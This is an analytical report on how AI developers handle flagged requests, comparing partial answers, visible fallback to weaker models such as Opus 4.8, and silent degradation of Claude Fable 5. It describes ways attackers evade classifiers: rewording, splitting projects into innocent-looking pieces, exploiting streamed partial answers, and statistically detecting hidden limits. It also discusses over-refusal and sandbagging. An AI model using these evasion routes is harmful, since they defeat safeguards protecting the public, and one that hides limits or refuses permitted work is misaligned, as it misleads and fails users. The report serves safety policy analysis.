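The trigger rarely fired on harmless prompts, and Llama-3.1's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell only from 74.6% to 74.3%. An older steering method with a less reliable trigger misclassified many mathematics problems as harmful requests and cut the score to 0.4%. About 96% of the prompts that set off the new trigger on Llama-3.1 were harmful, but so were roughly two in five of all the prompts in that test, which implies that the trigger fired on about 2% of the harmless ones. In the earlier hypothetical case of a million requests, that would mean about 20,000 false alarms, so the method would work well only if those users still got good answers.

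### How users react to partial answers

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate responses to potentially harmful requests, collecting ratings for 3,840 query-response pairs. Participants read a request and an innocent or harmful reason for making it. For example, a request for classic jokes might be made to fill a coffee-table book or to rework the jokes into something offensive. Participants then saw one of five types of response: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection, a partial answer or a full answer.

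Participants liked full answers best, even when the reason they had been given for the request was harmful. Partial answers came second and lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did. The reason for the request made almost no difference overall. Whether the response matched what the participant expected mattered most.

However, the partial answers in this study were closer to silently limited answers than to safe completions. Zheng and colleagues made them deliberately vague, with no sign that anything was missing, and describe the effect as an illusion of compliance. GPT-5, by contrast, openly refused to give the fireworks figures, which users might like less. The participants were also role-playing and had no real use for the information, so none of them later discovered that a pleasant answer had been no help.

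A more recent experiment gives another reason not to rely on satisfaction. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate a series of 18 responses, which included correct answers, false answers and refusals, depending on the group. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones.

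Nahar and colleagues also found that explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. The refusals they studied were about missing or conflicting information, not safety. If safety refusals work the same way, explanations would do little to satisfy a biologist whose questions keep triggering a classifier. Partial answers may not help much either, because an expert usually knows the general part already and wants the detail.

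Models seldom comply partially with openly harmful requests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and found partial compliance in 4% of the responses. The models refused in 77% of cases. Of those refusals, 39% also provided something safer, and 70% gave ethical or legal reasons, such as that the request was harmful. Someone whose harmless question resembled one of these prompts might get a lecture along with the refusal. Li and colleagues did not study how users react to this.

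Training may be one reason vague partial answers are rare. Developers often train models using a reward model, which is supposed to score answers according to what people prefer. Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models and found that they often ranked the vague partial answer last, although the study's human participants preferred it to every kind of refusal.

### What an attacker gains from partial answers

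A partial answer gives an attacker a weaker signal than a hard block does, because the lack of detail may only mean that the model has nothing more to offer. This advantage is lost if the model says what it left out.

Attackers can still gain by rewording a request. Uppaal and colleagues gave the models five versions of each dual-use prompt, all with the same meaning. On average, all five answers were safe for 53% of the prompts and all five were unsafe for 21%. For the other 25%, whether the answer was safe depended on the wording.

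Users might also risk less by retrying. A model that has learned to hold back detail doesn't raise a flag when it does this, so a company that doesn't also run a classifier has no flags to count. The company can avoid this by running a classifier that records the attempt while the model gives its partial answer.

The payoff is the bigger problem. Unlike a hard block, every partial answer contains some information, and harmless pieces may add up. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, studied what someone can learn from a set of answers that are each acceptable on their own. They measured how far the answers raised an attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question:

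leakage = *p*(after) × log(*p*(after) / *p*(before))

If the attacker's confidence in the right answer rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is about 2, using natural logarithms. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02 because the attacker's confidence is still very low.

The researchers tried this with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, on a model with a safety classifier checking both prompts and answers. On the biology questions, an attacker who combined innocent-looking answers gained about twice as much as one who used a jailbreak, and triggered fewer flags. These questions measure knowledge, not the ability to cause harm, such as by building a weapon. The model also wasn't trained on safe completions, and one that was might have revealed less in each answer.

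Checking a user's requests together, as Brown and colleagues did, works poorly when an attacker spreads them across accounts that the company can't link. Limiting what each answer reveals still reduces what such an attacker can collect.

Glukhov and colleagues propose a strict version of this, in which the company limits the expected leakage from any one answer. If the limit is ε and the worst possible answer would leak *L*, their example system gives the real answer with probability ε/*L* and otherwise returns an empty response. If *L* is below the limit, it always gives the real answer.

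Suppose a company wants to limit total leakage over ten questions to 1, so it allows 0.1 for each. This works only if the answers don't reveal more in combination than they do separately. If the worst answer could leak 0.5, the system would give the real answer only 20% of the time. Honest users would lose 80% of the model's value wherever the company applied the rule. The company would also have to know the most that any attacker could learn from an answer, whatever the attacker already knew, and it is hard to see how anyone could work that out for a real model.

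Random blanks are crude, and a well-written partial answer should lose less useful information. But Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on every defense that caps leakage in this way. Such a defense can remain very useful to honest users only if they want different information from attackers, or if its answers make attackers more confident of something harmless. The water engineer can manage with a different answer from the one the saboteur wants, but a fireworks technician who needs the exact firing figures can't. A company that wants to help the technician has to find out who is asking.

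## Passing flagged requests to another model

In a fallback, a company passes a flagged request to a second model, and the user gets that model's answer instead of a refusal. The company can do this without knowing who is asking.

The second model is usually less capable than the first, which limits what both honest and dishonest users can obtain. Anthropic handles most flagged cybersecurity and biology requests this way, and OpenAI's coding tool Codex reroutes some suspicious cybersecurity work to a weaker model. A company can instead choose a second model because it is more careful. That model may be at least as capable as the first, because the purpose is to give the user a better answer.

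### Switching to a more careful model

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Its main example was a conversation in which the user showed signs of acute distress. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and OpenAI said its tests had found that they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

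Many users were angry when they noticed the switch later that month. Some paying subscribers had chosen GPT-4o, an older model, for its warmth, and they objected that OpenAI was replacing it without notice whenever a conversation turned emotional. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, replied that the switch was temporary and applied message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. In October, OpenAI updated a faster model, GPT-5 Instant, and began sending these conversations to it instead. OpenAI said the updated model handled distress as well as the reasoning model did.

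After a false positive, someone writing a sad short story might get a cooler reply than they wanted. The reply may be just as well informed, so a test of the model's knowledge would not show any loss. The subscribers had lost a tone they liked and a choice they thought they had paid for.

This kind of fallback suits cases where the danger is a bad answer to a vulnerable person. It would make little sense for requests about weapons, because a flag would send them to a model that might be more capable, and safety would depend entirely on how that model responds. Anthropic sends requests on those topics to a less capable model.

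### How Claude Fable 5 hands over a request

Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, with some safeguards lifted. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic said that requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train another) would go to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model.

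According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company's apps rerun a blocked request on an Opus model in the same conversation, show a notice that the model has switched, and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request, in which case the user has to edit the message and try again.

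Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions, but the flags could be very crude. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch, though the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

A classifier can also fire after Fable 5 has started to answer. What happens next depends on whether the developer's program receives the text as the model writes it (streaming) or all at once.

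- With streaming, the words already sent stay where they are. Anthropic's system adds a marker, and the weaker model continues from that point.
- Without streaming, the system drops Fable 5's unfinished answer, and the weaker model starts again from the user's request.

Two models can therefore write parts of the same streamed answer. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the weaker model receives only the text of the unfinished answer, not Fable 5's private reasoning or any half-written commands to other software.

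### Why the conversation stays on the weaker model

After switching to Opus, the app keeps using it for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes back. The flagged request is still in the history, so sending the next message to Fable 5 would probably trigger another flag.

When developers use Anthropic's automatic fallback, the system keeps a record of the switch for about an hour. The record contains a fingerprint of the conversation, without the text, and the name of the model that answered. Later requests in that conversation go straight to the weaker model, which avoids an attempt that would probably fail. Anthropic doesn't guarantee this, and the system may try the stronger model again at any time.

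A false positive does more harm if the conversation stays on the weaker model. Suppose someone asks Fable 5 about a cancer drug, triggers a mistaken flag, and then spends the afternoon working on a difficult spreadsheet in the same conversation. Opus, the weaker model, handles all the spreadsheet work too, even though that work would not have triggered a flag. The user can switch back, but the old question may trigger the classifier again unless they edit it.

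*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that when several AI agents work on a task together, only the flagged agent moves to the weaker model, while the others stay on Fable 5. This limits the damage from a mistake, though one part of the finished work may be weaker than the rest.

### What developers have to set up

Developers who want a fallback in their own programs have to enable it in every request. They can easily omit the setting from a retry button or background task that builds its own requests, and then a flag produces a hard block.

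The simplest setting lets Anthropic choose the second model based on the topic of the flag. Developers can also name up to three models for the system to try in order. Each must be on Anthropic's list of permitted fallbacks for the original model, so a developer can't send blocked requests to whichever model has the lightest safeguards.

If the second, weaker model is overloaded, or the developer has used up their allowance for it, the system returns the original refusal. A company whose customers trigger many flags needs enough spare capacity on that model, or its fallback becomes a hard block at busy times. Anthropic's automatic fallback also doesn't cover requests submitted in large batches, so developers have to collect the refused requests and resend them.

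### How the design changed after launch

Anthropic extended the design to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, released later in 2026, and kept it for Fable 5.2 in November. The choice of second model now depends on both the topic and the model the user started with.

| Starting model | After a cybersecurity flag | After a biology flag |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
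| Fable 5 from August 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |

Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic judged it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to serious risk. It uses much the same biology safeguards as Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is better at biology than Opus 5, so Anthropic gave it classifiers like Fable 5's. These classifiers pass dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5 but don't affect everyday health questions. Opus 5.5 also falls back to Opus 5 on a narrow set of requests about building advanced AI.

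Cybersecurity fallbacks are rarer on Opus 5 than on Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Users can still have Opus 5 scan source code for vulnerabilities, but a request to write an exploit or run a penetration test may go to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's August 2026 update cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. To make the update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. The trade magazine R&D World pointed out that Anthropic had published neither the absolute false-positive rate nor the make-up of the test set. A fall from 20% of requests to 3% and a fall from 1% to 0.15% are both cuts of 85%, but users would notice the first far more.

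Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further drop in blocks. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. That claim matters as much as the percentages, because letting more harmful requests through would also reduce blocks.

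### Testing a model that keeps changing places

Fallback caused trouble for evaluators of Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 sometimes answered their test questions instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published in June 2026 in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, collected their reports.

| Test | Share of tasks that Fable 5 refused or passed on |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests | About 8% |
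| Humanity's Last Exam, which is part of that index | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks | About 35% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing company Vals AI | Nearly 100% |
| ProgramBench, a software benchmark | 100% |

These rates are higher than Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, which is unsurprising because the tests contain far more advanced science and programming than ordinary conversations do.

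Evaluators who used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had to search its logs to learn which model had answered, because the tool recorded the switch separately from the answer. Those who used their own programs got refusals unless they had turned on fallback. Evaluators then had to choose between counting Opus 4.8's answers, which measures the service that most users receive, and counting refusals as failures, which measures Fable 5 with a hard block.

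Vals AI published Fable 5's scores with and without fallback to another model. The overall score barely changed, from 75.14% with fallback to 74.92% without. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. It passed 17.6% of the tasks on which Opus took over. The tasks that triggered flags may have been harder or easier than the others, so the drop from 22.8% to 17.6% may overstate or understate the effect of fallback.

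The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because of a separate safeguard. Under that safeguard, Anthropic would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

Some of these problems are easy to fix. Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can now turn on Anthropic's fallback and record which model produced each answer. But a score for Fable 5 with its safeguards on still depends on the version of the classifiers, which Anthropic can retrain at any time. The August update alone would have changed how many biology questions reached the model.

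### The argument for a weaker model

The case for this kind of fallback has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The weaker model is useful to honest users whose requests trigger a flag.
2. The weaker model adds little to what attackers already have.
3. Therefore, a flag costs honest users little and attackers much.

Anthropic relied on the first premise at launch when it said that an answer from Opus 4.8 was a far better experience than a refusal from Fable 5. It addresses the second by saying that the fallback model can't help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 could. If the argument is sound, a company can flag far more requests than would be practical to refuse, as Anthropic did with almost all requests about biology.

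### Is the weaker model good enough for honest users?

The two GPQA scores are the best available evidence that it often is. On the same harmless questions, the score was 37.6 percentage points higher with fallback than with a hard block. Without fallback, 44.4% of the questions ended in a refusal or a wrong answer, so Fable 5 refused at most that share. If both scores come from the same set of Fable 5 answers, Opus 4.8 must have answered at least about 85% of the refused questions correctly (37.6 ÷ 44.4).

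A company can tolerate many more false positives if the weaker model has a high success rate. If that model satisfies a share *q* of the honest users sent to it, each false positive does on average only 1 − *q* as much harm as it would under a hard block, so the company can make 1/(1 − *q*) times as many for the same total harm. In the earlier hypothetical case, a hard block left about 5,000 honest requests unanswered. If a weaker model handled 85% of them properly, only about 750 would be left, so the company could flag almost seven times as many harmless requests before it did the same harm.

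But GPQA has a fixed set of questions, and strong models already answer most of them correctly. A professional biologist may want help that no older model can give. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred the molecular biology hypotheses of Mythos 5 to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Mythos-class models also outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Fable 5 has the same abilities, but a biologist whose requests go to another model can't use them. Anthropic said in August that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

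If the weaker model satisfied 30% of such users, the company could make only 1.4 times as many mistakes as under a hard block. These users would be even worse off if they stayed on Opus after the switch, because most of their work is on the flagged topic.

The biologist's loss is also hard to avoid, because Anthropic restricts the tasks at which Fable 5 is much better than older models. There would be little reason to withhold Fable 5 if a weaker model were nearly as good, so professionals who do these tasks for honest reasons lose a great deal when their requests go to the weaker model. Fallback works best for mistaken flags on easy questions, such as "What is protein?", which both models would answer well.

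### Does the weaker model help attackers?

A fallback to Opus 4.8 seems to give an attacker almost nothing new, because anyone can already choose Opus 4.8, and its own safeguards still apply. Anthropic had separately decided, before Fable 5 existed, that Opus 4.8 was safe to offer to the public.

The weaker model also has to be much less capable at the tasks that cause concern. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) states that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, supports only the more modest claim that switching models removed the extra ability. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 wherever its classifiers made it fall back. These results don't show that Opus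 4.8's own abilities are harmless, and the fact that it has its own safeguards suggests they aren't.

The cap has a small gap when an answer is streamed. If a classifier fires partway through, the attacker keeps whatever Fable 5 has already written, and Opus 4.8 builds on it. This matters less the earlier the classifier fires. Anthropic could close the gap by always discarding the unfinished answer, as it already does when answers aren't streamed, but honest users would then see text disappear.

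Attackers who combine models are a bigger problem. Fallback limits only the answers to flagged requests, but an attacker can divide a project so that the hardest parts look harmless. Fable 5 answers those parts itself, and the attacker gives the openly harmful remainder to a weaker model or does it without one. Brown and colleagues tested a similar attack, which split questions into pieces that mostly looked innocent, so even with a fallback, the stronger model would have answered many of them.

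The second premise therefore holds for a single request that the classifier catches, but not for a whole project if the classifier misses the difficult parts.

### What a flag costs each side

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because it doesn't account for what the company would have done otherwise. An attacker whose request is flagged gets less from Opus 4.8 than from Fable 5, but would have gotten nothing from a hard block. Fallback therefore gives an attacker slightly more per request than refusal does.

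Passing flagged requests to a weaker model improves safety indirectly, by letting a company flag more requests. Suppose a company is willing to refuse 1% of harmless requests and, at that threshold, catches 80% of harmful ones. With a fallback model, it might be willing to flag 5% of harmless requests and catch 95% of harmful ones. The share of harmful requests that reach the strongest model would fall from 20% to 5%, but the other 95% would get weaker help. If the company keeps the old threshold and replaces its refusals with fallbacks, the change benefits only honest users.

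Anthropic used the wider boundary. In tests of offensive cybersecurity tasks, it set Fable 5 to block flagged requests instead of passing them to another model, and Fable 5 made no progress on any task. Nobody tried to get around the classifiers, so the tests show that the boundary was wide but not how well it would withstand an attack.

Passing flagged requests to a weaker model can also get a new model to honest users sooner. Anthropic says that waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Programmers could use the model in June because the company was willing to give biologists a weaker one. The earlier release helped programmers, but biologists would have lost little from a delay, since Fable 5 was of almost no use for biology at launch.

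### A cap that moves

Fallback caps the payoff of a flagged request at the level of the second model, and newer models raise that level. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5.5 without safeguards outscored the unreleased abilities of Fable 5.1, which the company measures by testing Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, gives these results:

| Test | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.1 |
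|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| CVE Rediscovery (finding known software flaws) | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 82.6% | 79.1% |

Anthropic added classifiers to Opus 5.5 and kept sending flagged requests to older models. If it had always passed them to its newest Opus model without restricting that model too, an attacker who triggered a flag could have received help at about the level Anthropic had tried to withhold. The most capable model available for flagged cybersecurity requests remained Opus 4.8 from June to November 2026. For flagged biology requests, the limit rose once, to Opus 5, which Anthropic says is better at biology than Opus 4.8.

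Keeping an old model as the fallback limits the capability available to flagged requests, but honest users who get flagged lose more each time the main model improves. A security question that falls back from Fable 5.2 goes to the same model as it did in June, although the main model is now much stronger. These users may switch to another company's model if its answers are much better than the fallback's.

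Raising the cap isn't always dangerous, because the other tools available to attackers also improve. Anthropic can justify a stronger fallback model if attackers can already get equivalent help from models that anyone can download. It would need to test this for each topic, because a model that gives attackers no extra help in cybersecurity might still give them some in virology.

### What an attacker still learns

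A labeled fallback reveals a flag as clearly as a refusal does, so someone searching for the classifier's boundary can use either one. If they get a request past the classifier, Fable 5 answers it in full and the cap doesn't apply.

Fallback also does little to make each attempt harder or more expensive. Returning to the stronger model after a switch takes some effort, and Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, but neither requires the attacker to find a new account. The company still has to count flags and act on them.

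Repeated flags from one account may be better evidence of probing when flagged requests go to a weaker model, though, because honest users who get a good answer from it have less reason to rephrase and try again. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this. The effect would probably be weakest among biologists and security professionals, who need the stronger model and whose questions look most like an attacker's.

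Anthropic could weaken the signal by removing the notice and the label. It tried something similar when it hid its limits on requests about building advanced AI, but it now passes those requests to another model openly.

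## Limiting answers without telling the user

Silent degradation means making answers to flagged requests worse without telling the user. The answer still comes from the model the user chose, and it looks ordinary.

Limiting answers without telling the user resembles sandbagging, which means deliberately hiding an ability. A post from Anthropic's alignment researchers illustrates sandbagging with a story in which the writer had decided not to hand out any more raisins but claimed that there were none left. A user who gets a refusal knows that the company won't help, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer without being told will probably conclude that the model can't.

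A company can keep the whole policy secret, or it can publish the policy but not tell users when it is being applied. Publishing the policy helps users a little, because they can avoid using the model for work the policy might cover.

| Situation | Does the company limit the answer on purpose? | Can the user learn of the policy? | Does the user know when it applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible fallback | Yes | Yes | Yes |
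| Published policy, hidden uses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Secret policy | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary failure by the model | No | There is no policy | Does not arise |

The user cannot tell from a bad answer which of the last three rows applies, and most objections to silent degradation follow from this.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it promised to tell users about every fallback in the three areas its announcement listed. A fourth area, the development of frontier (most advanced) language models, appeared only in the 319-page system card. Anthropic's examples were systems for a model's main training, software that spreads training over many machines, and the design of specialized chips. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reproduces the card's original wording on this fourth area.

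Fable 5 would go on answering these requests itself, but less effectively. The system card named three possible methods:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction.
- **Steering vectors** are patterns that the system adds to the model's internal numbers as it writes, as Kwon and colleagues did to encourage constructive refusals.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small set of extra or selected parameters and leaves the rest of the model alone. A company could switch these on for flagged requests only.

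Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equal safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban does little to stop people willing to break it. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the company later said its main targets were foreign adversaries.

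Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The estimate doesn't show how much of that traffic would come from the developers Anthropic wanted to slow down.

Willison (2026) thought this was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent intervention of this kind (*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Criticism spread within hours of the launch. Goldman (2026) collected reactions from open-source developers and people who usually side with Anthropic on safety (*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the claim that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while holding everyone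 else back.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. It called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time, whereas it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might now see more false positives while the company refined the new classifiers.

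The change didn't satisfy everyone. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development altogether. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, praised the quick response but said it did not fully restore trust. Mowshowitz considered the matter mostly solved.

These reactions are poor evidence about secrecy alone, because many critics objected both to the hidden limits and to a company withholding help from its competitors and calling this safety. An equally hidden limit on requests about nerve agents might have caused much less anger.

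### An earlier case at OpenAI

OpenAI had run into a milder version of the problem in February 2026. Its documentation page *Cyber Safety* warned that the company might reroute work from its GPT-5.3-Codex model to the older GPT-5.2 if automated systems mistook the work for risky cybersecurity activity, but some users didn't learn when this applied to them. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on Hacker News, one customer said the tool became slower and felt different partway through the day. The customer turned on detailed logs and found the older model's name in them.

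OpenAI said it planned to add notices throughout Codex, with a link to its verification program, according to *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its developer forum. The notices may have been missing because the work was unfinished, whereas Anthropic deliberately did not tell users.

### The argument for hiding the flag

Anthropic's explanation implies an argument with four steps:

1. Attackers improve their requests by learning which ones the classifier flagged.
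2. Hiding the flag takes that information away.
3. A classifier that attackers can't probe can have a narrower boundary.
4. With a narrower boundary, fewer honest users get flagged, so they are better off.

The evidence for the first step is good. In the simulation by Sun and colleagues, attackers who learned only whether each request had passed did almost as well as attackers with inside knowledge. The evidence for the other steps is weaker.

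### Can an attacker detect a worse answer?

An attacker who isn't told that answers are being limited can still judge their quality. This is hard for essays but easier for code, which can be checked with automatic tests. The attacker can try two wordings on many similar coding tasks and compare the pass rates.

If the pass rate is *p*₁ without the limit and *p*₂ with it, the number of answers needed for each wording is roughly

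*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This sample is large enough to detect a real difference four times out of five, with a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there. Suppose a model normally passes 80% of the tests.

| Pass rate with the limit | Share of the normal help that remains | Answers needed for each wording |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | about 20 |
| 60% | 75% | about 80 |
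| 75% | 94% | about 1,100 |

When users see a notice, an attacker needs only one request to learn whether the classifier flagged it. Limiting answers secretly therefore makes probing much harder, but attackers will soon notice if the company cuts the quality of answers sharply. They may never notice a small cut, but it leaves them with nearly all the help.

If each attempt in the earlier hypothetical search took 80 answers to judge, the cost would rise from $40 to $3,200. That is about what the search would cost if the company showed its flags and closed accounts after 20 of them. Both figures are rough, because a program long enough to test would cost far more than two cents to generate, while an efficient search wouldn't need so much certainty about every wording.

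The comparison also requires some answers that the company hasn't limited. In the comments on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one reader expected a government-backed team to recognize the limited answers after a few hours of study and then treat them like refusals. Another doubted that anyone who had never seen Fable 5's full ability in AI research would find them easy to recognize. If every wording an attacker tries triggers the limit, the results will be equally mediocre, and the attacker may decide that the model isn't very good at the task.

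The evidence on whether users notice hidden limits is mixed. The Codex customer detected a silent switch, but did so from the speed and a log entry, and Fable 5's hidden limits involved no switch to another model. A commenter on the essay got a visible downgrade to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The work was so good that the commenter would not have known without the notice. Neither person was running a systematic comparison, as a determined attacker would.

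### Does secrecy make the filter narrower?

If attackers can't find a classifier's boundary, a company can in principle shrink its safety margin. Anthropic's warning about extra false positives after the reversal is consistent with this, but Anthropic would have expected more mistakes from any classifier it had to deploy in a hurry.

Later events suggest that, given time, a developer can get much of the benefit of secrecy without hiding limits from users. In its August update, Anthropic sharply cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks while still telling users about each one. In September, it reported that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, even though it had chosen a wider safety margin because the new model was more capable.

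A hidden classifier might have improved even more, so these results don't refute Anthropic's claim. They fit a more modest version of it, that secrecy let the company release a narrow safeguard in June without first spending weeks making it robust. A company that can wait a few weeks, or use a broad filter in the meantime, has much less reason to hide its flags.

### Why not hide the flags for weapons?

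According to the essay on silent safeguards, it seems odd to use secrecy only for AI development and announce every flag for biological weapons if secrecy makes attacks harder. In its hypothetical example, a model pretends to look for weaknesses in a computer system and reports only trivial ones. An attacker would struggle to tell whether the model had held back or had found nothing serious.

Anthropic's statement about speed may explain part of the difference. The company had run classifiers for biological and chemical weapons on earlier models, so it already had visible safeguards to build on.

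Whether a hidden limit is enough probably also depends on the kind of harm. A company that wants to slow a competitor benefits from making the competitor's work 20% less productive. But someone developing biological weapons could still cause a catastrophe at 80% productivity, so the company needs a firm limit on the help an attacker can get. Falling back to a model whose abilities the company has already tested provides that limit. It is harder to establish how much a hidden adjustment reduces a model's help, and a large adjustment is easy to detect.

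False positives would also be more dangerous than with a refusal. If a hospital's security team asks a model to check its software, and the model reports that it found nothing serious without disclosing that it limited the check, the hospital may leave a real weakness unrepaired. If the model had refused, the team would have used another tool.

### When an honest user relies on the answer

The same danger exists in AI development. Suppose a weather institute is training a forecasting model on 64 machines. An engineer there asks Fable 5 for code that saves the model's progress and restarts the run if a machine fails. The classifier mistakes the request for work on a frontier language model, so the engineer gets code that passes a quick test but mishandles a rare case in which the machines save different versions. When a machine fails three weeks later, the institute loses the run.

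After a refusal, the engineer would have spent perhaps a day writing the code or finding another model. A visible fallback to Opus 4.8 might have produced the same mistake, but the notice would have given the engineer a reason to test the code more carefully.

If the refusal wastes 8 hours of work and the lost run wastes 400, silent degradation does more harm on average than refusal once it raises the chance of losing the run by more than 2 percentage points (8 ÷ 400). That increase is measured against the code the engineer would have used after a refusal. The threshold would be higher for a throwaway script and much lower for software that controls medical equipment.

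Engineers decide how much to test code partly from experience. An engineer who has had months of excellent code from Fable 5 will reasonably check it less, and has no way of knowing when an answer has been limited. This weakens one possible defense of secrecy, that engineers should test all code anyway because unrestricted models make mistakes too.

Anthropic's limits were also not necessarily designed to introduce errors. The company expected them to have little effect on the model's behavior beyond making it less useful for frontier development, and a limited answer might only have been slower or less inventive. Still, such interventions can have side effects. Anthropic disclosed that early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning and signs of apparent distress. The launched version didn't increase the signs of distress, but that doesn't show how many extra mistakes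 would have reached users.

A false positive may also do more damage to the engineer's small institute than a correct flag does to the intended target, a rival AI company. The institute probably lacks the rival's resources to run 80 comparisons and test every component before a large training run.

### What else honest users lose

Users can't report a false positive they never see. When Fable 5 downgraded the question "What is protein?", users could post the result and Anthropic could see that something was wrong. Anthropic could partly replace such reports by having staff review a sample of the hidden flags, since it keeps Fable 5's prompts and answers for 30 days. But reviewers would often have to guess what the user was working on, which the user could have explained in a report.

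Hidden limits also make test results harder to interpret. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic reported 88% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5, and said that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts had fallen back to Opus 4.8. Because the system recorded those fallbacks, readers have a likely explanation for the lower score. If the limit had been hidden, outside testers would have seen only the lower score and might have concluded that the model was weaker.

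A limit that applies to 0.03% of traffic would not affect most tests. It would matter most for tests of how well a model can do AI research, which governments and safety researchers use to judge whether AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic can let chosen evaluators test the unrestricted model, but independent researchers with ordinary accounts would still have the problem.

Safety researchers had a more immediate worry, that the limits would affect their own work, because much of it involves training models or studying their internals, which is close to frontier development. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that its writer asked many friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether the limits would affect them. They became very reluctant to use Fable 5, so the policy may have deprived them of the model's help even if the classifier never flagged a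 request.

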